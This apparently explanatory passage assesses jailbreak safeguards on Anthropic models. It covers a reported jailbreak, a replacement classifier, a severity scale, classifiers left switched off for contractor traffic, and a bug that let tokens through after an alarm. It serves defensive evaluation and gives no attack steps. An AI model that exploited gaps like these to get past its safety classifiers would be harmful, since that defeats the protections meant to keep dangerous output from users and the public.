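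Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon and other companies reported another jailbreak. The US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. They disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and non-universal, while the government stressed the credibility of the partner that had reported it.

Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the classifier stops that technique, but not that it stops others of the same class. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of previous models, which means they also block more harmless security work. Without results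 at equal false-refusal rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the protection comes from better detection and how much from the larger margin.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from "none" to "critical". The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. In its system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. There could still be jailbreaks at the level below, and this finding can't be compared directly with a count of vulnerabilities per thousand queries. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's less restricted counterpart, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.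 Good classifiers can make this kind of decline in the underlying model harder to notice.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, so no attacker had to defeat them. There was a smaller failure in the 2025 bounty, where one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak but turned out to rely on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. A test that runs the classifiers separately from the product would miss both failures. To catch them, the developer has to send its test attacks through every route by which people reach the model.
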